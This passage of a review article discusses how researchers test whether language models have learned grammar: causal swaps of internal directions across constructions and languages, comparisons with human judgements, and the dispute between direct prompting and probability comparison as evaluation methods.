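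Because the method trains *a*, it can overfit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested it on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, and the learned directions generalised poorly. The paper also used activation patching, which copies the whole output of one component and needs no training. Its results were stable and confirmed a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences. In Pythia 1B, three attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones, accounted for much of the effect in all seven constructions. Strengthening these heads raised or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms.

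Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism for NPIs. The most important components differed between, for example, conditionals and superlatives. The difference from the earlier findings may come from architecture, since their models were transformers and the earlier ones were LSTMs. The findings may also be compatible, because different components can pass the same information to the point where the model predicts the next word. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found two mechanisms even for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence.

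A mechanism shared across constructions can also be sensitive to particular words. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what he hates art and loves", although both take an object out of one of two joined verb phrases. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) learned a filler-gap direction from ordinary embedded questions and applied it to 33 such phrases. It worked better for phrases where the model predicted a gap more strongly. The model thus uses its ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences, to a degree that depends on the verbs. A construction with restrictions on its slots would predict this dependence, but a strict rule would not.

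### The same swap in other languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 15 languages and four models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. For each of subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences, they learned a direction in one language and applied it to the same construction in another. Swaps along these directions worked across languages, and their effects were well above those for unrelated constructions or arbitrary pairs of output words.

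The directions might have captured translations, such as "man" and Italian "uomo", instead of grammar. Two results count against this. For agreement and filler-gap sentences, transfer stayed broadly above the controls when Boguraev and colleagues changed the words that the model had to predict. Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar syntax, at every position they tested. However, such languages also share more cognates and word pieces, and there were too few data to separate these factors.

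### Common machinery and the linguist's concept

If a direction learned from questions also controls the model's predictions in clefts, the model shares some processing between the two constructions. But the experiment doesn't identify what the direction represents, because any property that distinguishes the source from the base in all the test sentences would give the same result.

In the multilingual study's agreement sentences, for example, the subject is also the first noun, as in "The man near the cabinet is". A model that followed the shortcut "agree with the first noun" would need to carry that noun's number to the verb, and swapping the number would change the verb in every language with the same word order. The experiment would then find a mechanism shared across languages, even though that mechanism only implemented a surface heuristic.

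A direction may also capture only part of a concept. Boguraev and colleagues point out that English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual for two things. A swap learned in English might therefore work less well in Arabic, but the method would not show that the dual was the cause. Components can also be more general than the concept. Strengthening Kumon and Yanaka's three heads also improved scores on islands, NPIs and agreement across attractors, so the heads may track relations between distant words rather than only gaps.

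These experiments used known words, and Li and Kim leave tests with nonce words to future work. The closest experiment is Kim and Lee's, in which changing an invented word's embedding along one direction switched the article from "a" to "an". For agreement, researchers could learn a direction for grammatical number from sentences like "The man near the cabinet" and apply it to an invented noun in "Near the windows, the dax of the boys ...". If changing the grammatical number of "dax" changed the verb, and changing that of "windows" or "boys" did not, neither stored word pairs nor the two noun-order shortcuts could explain the result.

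## Comparing models with people on the same items

People sometimes break grammatical rules they know. English speakers often prefer sentences like "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low", where the verb agrees with "forces" instead of "readiness". Researchers don't take this as evidence that the speakers lack the concept of a singular subject. When a model makes the same error, researchers need to know how often people make it on the same items before interpreting it.

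### How people do on difficult items

When White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP with rarer words, the models' accuracy fell only slightly on average but clearly in some paradigms. To find out whether the sentences had become harder, they asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs. In the paradigms where the models declined, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% with the most common vocabulary to 87.7% with the rarest. The speakers also left 32.5% of the pairs with the rarest words undecided, compared with 15.6% of those with the most common words, and often said they did not know a word.

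For the pairs that the speakers did decide, this gives a *T* of (87.7 − 50)/(97.7 − 50), or 0.79. A model with the same *T* on those pairs would generalise as well as the people who judged them. The models lost 6.7 points on the judged pairs in these paradigms, but 4.2 points when White and Arase counted only pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended. More than a third of the models' loss therefore came from pairs that people also found doubtful.

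*Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) compares people with BERT on meaningful and meaningless sentences. It uses nine sentence structures from Marvin and Linzen, with 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless pairs for each. The 270 participants saw both versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and chose the better one. BERT had to fill in the verb.

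BERT and people both judged agreement less accurately in meaningless sentences. People's accuracy fell in every structure except the simplest, so people also use meaning when they judge agreement. BERT's accuracy fell further than people's, especially in sentences with an attractor. Across the nine structures, BERT's accuracy was correlated with people's, with an R² (the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other predicts) of 0.61 for meaningful sentences and 0.65 for meaningless ones.

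The exceptions are more informative than the overall match. In "The author that the mechanics like smiles", the verb "like" comes directly after its subject, "mechanics", yet people lost more accuracy on it than BERT did when they could not use meaning as a guide. A reader has to keep "the author" in mind while working out the relative clause, but a model that follows the shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" gets "like" right. BERT's larger losses with attractors fit the same shortcut. Lasri and colleagues also suggest that BERT relies more on nearby words than people do.

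The comparison has two weaknesses. The meaningless sentences had a wider vocabulary than the meaningful ones, so part of each drop in score may come from the words rather than the missing meaning. For meaningful sentences, BERT's score came from Marvin and Linzen's whole set, while people judged only 30 pairs per structure. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

### Competence and performance

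In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory and attention. Linguists standardly use this distinction to explain why people break rules they know. For example, many people accept sentences like "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which lacks a verb for "the athlete". On this account, they know that every subject needs a verb but lose track of how many verbs the sentence needs.

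Researchers can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure. Those who believe that a model knows the grammar can attribute all its errors to performance. Sceptics can do the same for people's errors while treating every error by a model as proof that it doesn't know the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses the sceptics' habit as "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability.

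An appeal to performance becomes testable when it says in advance which items will go wrong and what will remove the errors.

| Explanation of the errors | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Readers lose track of a long sentence | Fewer errors with more time, or with a shorter sentence of the same structure |
| A model has the rule but favours common verb forms | Errors only where the wrong form is the more common one, and an internal state that still contains the subject's number |
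| A model has the rule but handles the question badly | High accuracy when researchers compare the probabilities of the same sentences |

If the prediction fails, the model's mistakes can't be excused as performance errors. Millière considers what performance errors could mean for a model, which doesn't get tired or distracted. He finds the closest parallel in models whose internal mechanisms compete, so that one sometimes overrides another that would have given the right answer. BERT's preference for "combat" over "combats" may be such a case, because Wei and colleagues could still recover the correct grammatical number from its internal states.

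### Asking models for a judgement

The third explanation in the table is central to a dispute about how to test models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, as linguists ask people to do. They wrote 40 grammatical and 40 ungrammatical sentences covering eight phenomena, and asked of each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They put every sentence ten times to two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and to the ChatGPT of February 2023. Eighty people also judged the sentences ten times each, but each person saw only one phenomenon.

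The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Since half the sentences were grammatical, this implies they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 67% of the ungrammatical ones. No model did better than guessing on ungrammatical sentences. The models also changed their answer from one repetition to the next roughly one time in five. People did far better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more accurate and more stable with repetition.

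Dentella and colleagues expected critics to object that the models had not understood the question. They replied that a claim of human-like ability cannot be refuted if its defenders may reject every test that works for people.

### Comparing probabilities instead

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reused Dentella and colleagues' sentences but paired each with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except sentences like the one about the trophy. People's yes-or-no answers on those sentences had been right only 47.1% of the time.

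They also compared the models with people item by item. The more surprising a sentence was to the model relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. These correlations are weaker evidence of fine agreement than they seem, because half the sentences were grammatical and half were not, and a model that merely separated the two groups would produce a strong correlation. Correlations within each group would show whether the models also agree with people about which errors are worse.

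Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Other participants accepted "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do. Some of the human "errors" were therefore differences between speakers, and a model that gave the same answer as a large minority of people would have been marked wrong.

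Finally, they repeated the direct question with the exact wording people had seen, including the instruction to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still scored close to guessing, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

In their *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella made three main objections:

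- **Relative judgements.** People judged single sentences, while the models had only to rank two. When Leivada and colleagues looked for the probability threshold that best separated the single sentences, it classified 60% correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.
- **Human data.** Nobody had asked people to compare the new pairs, so the comparison set the models' probabilities against people's yes-or-no answers.
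- **Coding.** In the repeated test, Hu and colleagues had accepted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C".

The first objection is the weakest, because Hu and colleagues later showed that even a model that has learned the grammar should fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability when the sentences are unpaired. The second is fair, and researchers can address it by giving people the same pairs, as Lasri and colleagues did. The third matters only if there were many such replies, and Leivada and colleagues give one example.

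Dentella and colleagues' result is a valid measure of how well three early models answered a question about grammar. But it is poor evidence that the models lacked grammatical knowledge, since two of them ranked nearly all the pairs correctly.

### What speaks for each method

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already found that direct questions and probability comparisons give different results, and that direct questions tend to underestimate what a model has learned. An argument from the 2025 theory of minimal pairs explains why. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned every pattern of English and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, and it works for base models, which have learned to continue text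 but have not been trained to follow instructions.

Direct questions let people and models do the same task in the same words, and they work with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Researchers can also ask about one sentence at a time, or ask for a rating. Millière cites a 2024 study by Ambridge and Blything in which GPT-3 rated sentences on a five-point scale. Its ratings of English causatives, such as "Dad boiled some water", correlated very highly with people's. GPT-3's trouble with yes-or-no questions may therefore have come partly from the form of the question.

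Newer models answer such questions much better. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports scores of 0.68 to 0.94 for current models on ordinary sentences, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On sentences that linguists had selected because models get them wrong, the models caught 44% of the faulty sentences and accepted 54% of the correct ones, which is no better than guessing, as expected given the selection. They still had a slight bias towards accepting sentences, flagging 45% of them when half had errors.

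*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, November 2026) compared the two methods on 1,444 sentence pairs and 19 open models with one to 12 billion parameters. The researchers first compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. Then they labelled the sentences A and B, asked the model which one was standard Ukrainian, and asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, because they nearly always chose the same letter.

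The researchers conclude that the prompted scores of such models reflect position instead of grammar. This is right for a score from a single order, but they average the two orders, which cancels out a preference for one letter. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 points and the correct sentence by 1 point. Its preference for the correct sentence is 4 points when that sentence is A and −2 points when it is B. Its answers are inconsistent, but the average is +1. Gemma 3 12B, a base model, was consistent on only 19% of pairs and still scored 84.6% with this average. A preference for one letter alone could not produce that score, so the model must have responded to the sentences too.

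Only four models chose the same sentence both times in more than 60% of pairs, and all four had been trained to follow instructions. Three of them showed no significant difference between the two methods. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, scored 76.6% by probability and 73.1% by prompting. The gap between the methods is therefore small here for models that can answer the question, but this evidence comes from only four models, none with more than eight billion parameters.

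The study also shows a weakness of comparing probabilities. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative form of a name when addressing someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models usually gave the ordinary form a higher probability, averaging 15.3% accuracy on these pairs, compared with 95.1% on subject-verb agreement. Part of the cause is that the vocative often takes more word pieces, which tends to lower a sentence's total probability. One model adapted to Ukrainian rose from 56% to 95% when the researchers divided each sentence's log-probability by its number of pieces.

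The answer key follows published reference works, and the two native speakers who checked it marked which form was standard, not which one they would use. On the calques, phrases modelled on Russian, the models failed mostly where Ukrainians commonly use the non-standard phrase. A model can fail such an item because it has learned what people write. Ratings of how natural each form sounds, from speakers who have not seen the key, would distinguish these failures from those where the model has not learned the language.

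### Ratings of sentences from linguistics publications

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommended the LI-Adger dataset, a set of sentences each rated by many people on a scale where 0 is average. It contains 519 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. Each type comes in eight versions with the same structure and different words.

| Sentence | Linguists' label | Average rating |
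|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | Acceptable | 1.45 |
| John tried himself to win. | Unacceptable | −0.87 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | Acceptable | 1.23 |
| Sarah accurately counted the change. | Unacceptable | 1.21 |

People see a large difference in the first pair and almost none in the second. A benchmark that scores answers only as right or wrong would count a model's failure on either pair equally.

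Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested BabyBERTa and several related models. All of them scored further below people than they had on BLiMP. A model that uses only the previous two words, with scores corrected by SLOR, did as well as the BabyBERTa models. Matching BabyBERTa on this dataset is therefore no evidence of grammatical knowledge.

If people and models respond mainly to structure, their scores should vary little among the eight versions of a type. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. The neural models' average scores for each type also correlated much more strongly with one another than with people's ratings.

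Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that the models do not judge sentences as people do. That is true of the scores, but the test is a poor measure of grammar because even a model with perfect grammar would give different scores to sentences with different words. The model that looks two words back has almost no grammar, yet it came closest to people, at 0.331, when its scores were plain log-probabilities. A better test is whether the difference in score within a pair stays the same from one set of words to the next. Nobody seems to have published this for this dataset.

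### Whether tests for people can apply to models

Some researchers reject the whole comparison. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, published in the Northern European Journal of Language Technology, argue as follows:

1. Linguists designed their traditional tests to investigate human competence.
2. Language models do not learn language in the way people do, and they do not have competence in the human sense.
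3. Similar output does not imply a similar process. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but by very different means.
4. Tests of performance can therefore measure what a model does, but tests of competence cannot show that it has competence.

*Position: Stop evaluating AI with human tests*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument about intelligence and personality tests, which psychologists calibrated on people.

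A linguist can draw conclusions about a speaker's grammar from answers about a few sentences, because there is already plenty of evidence that speakers have a grammar. We have no such background evidence for a model. This is a strong argument against inferring that a model has grammatical knowledge from a score of 95%, even though the same score can justify a conclusion about a person's grammar.

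The third step doesn't count against nonce-word and transfer tests, because they don't assume that models and people share a mechanism. Berko's reasoning about "gutches" applies to any learner. Researchers don't need to know how a model works internally to test whether it extends "blork" to passives after seeing it only in active sentences.

Callegari and Simonsen could accept these tests as tests of performance. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether "competence" means the system that people have, which no score can establish, or a generalisation that extends to new words and constructions, which these tests measure.

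Human results still matter on this second meaning because they show how far speakers extend a pattern to new words, as when people say "sungi" or avoid "the asneld cat". A model that extended the pattern further than people do would not have learned the pattern of English, however regular its answers were.

A model can also follow the grammar too well to resemble people. Millière notes that the largest models rarely make grammatical mistakes. In a 2022 study he cites, the small version of GPT-2 predicted people's reading times for each word better than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 is better at predicting the next word. Researchers testing whether a model has learned agreement should therefore use people's errors as a guide to which items are hard, while those modelling human sentence processing need a model that makes the same errors people do.
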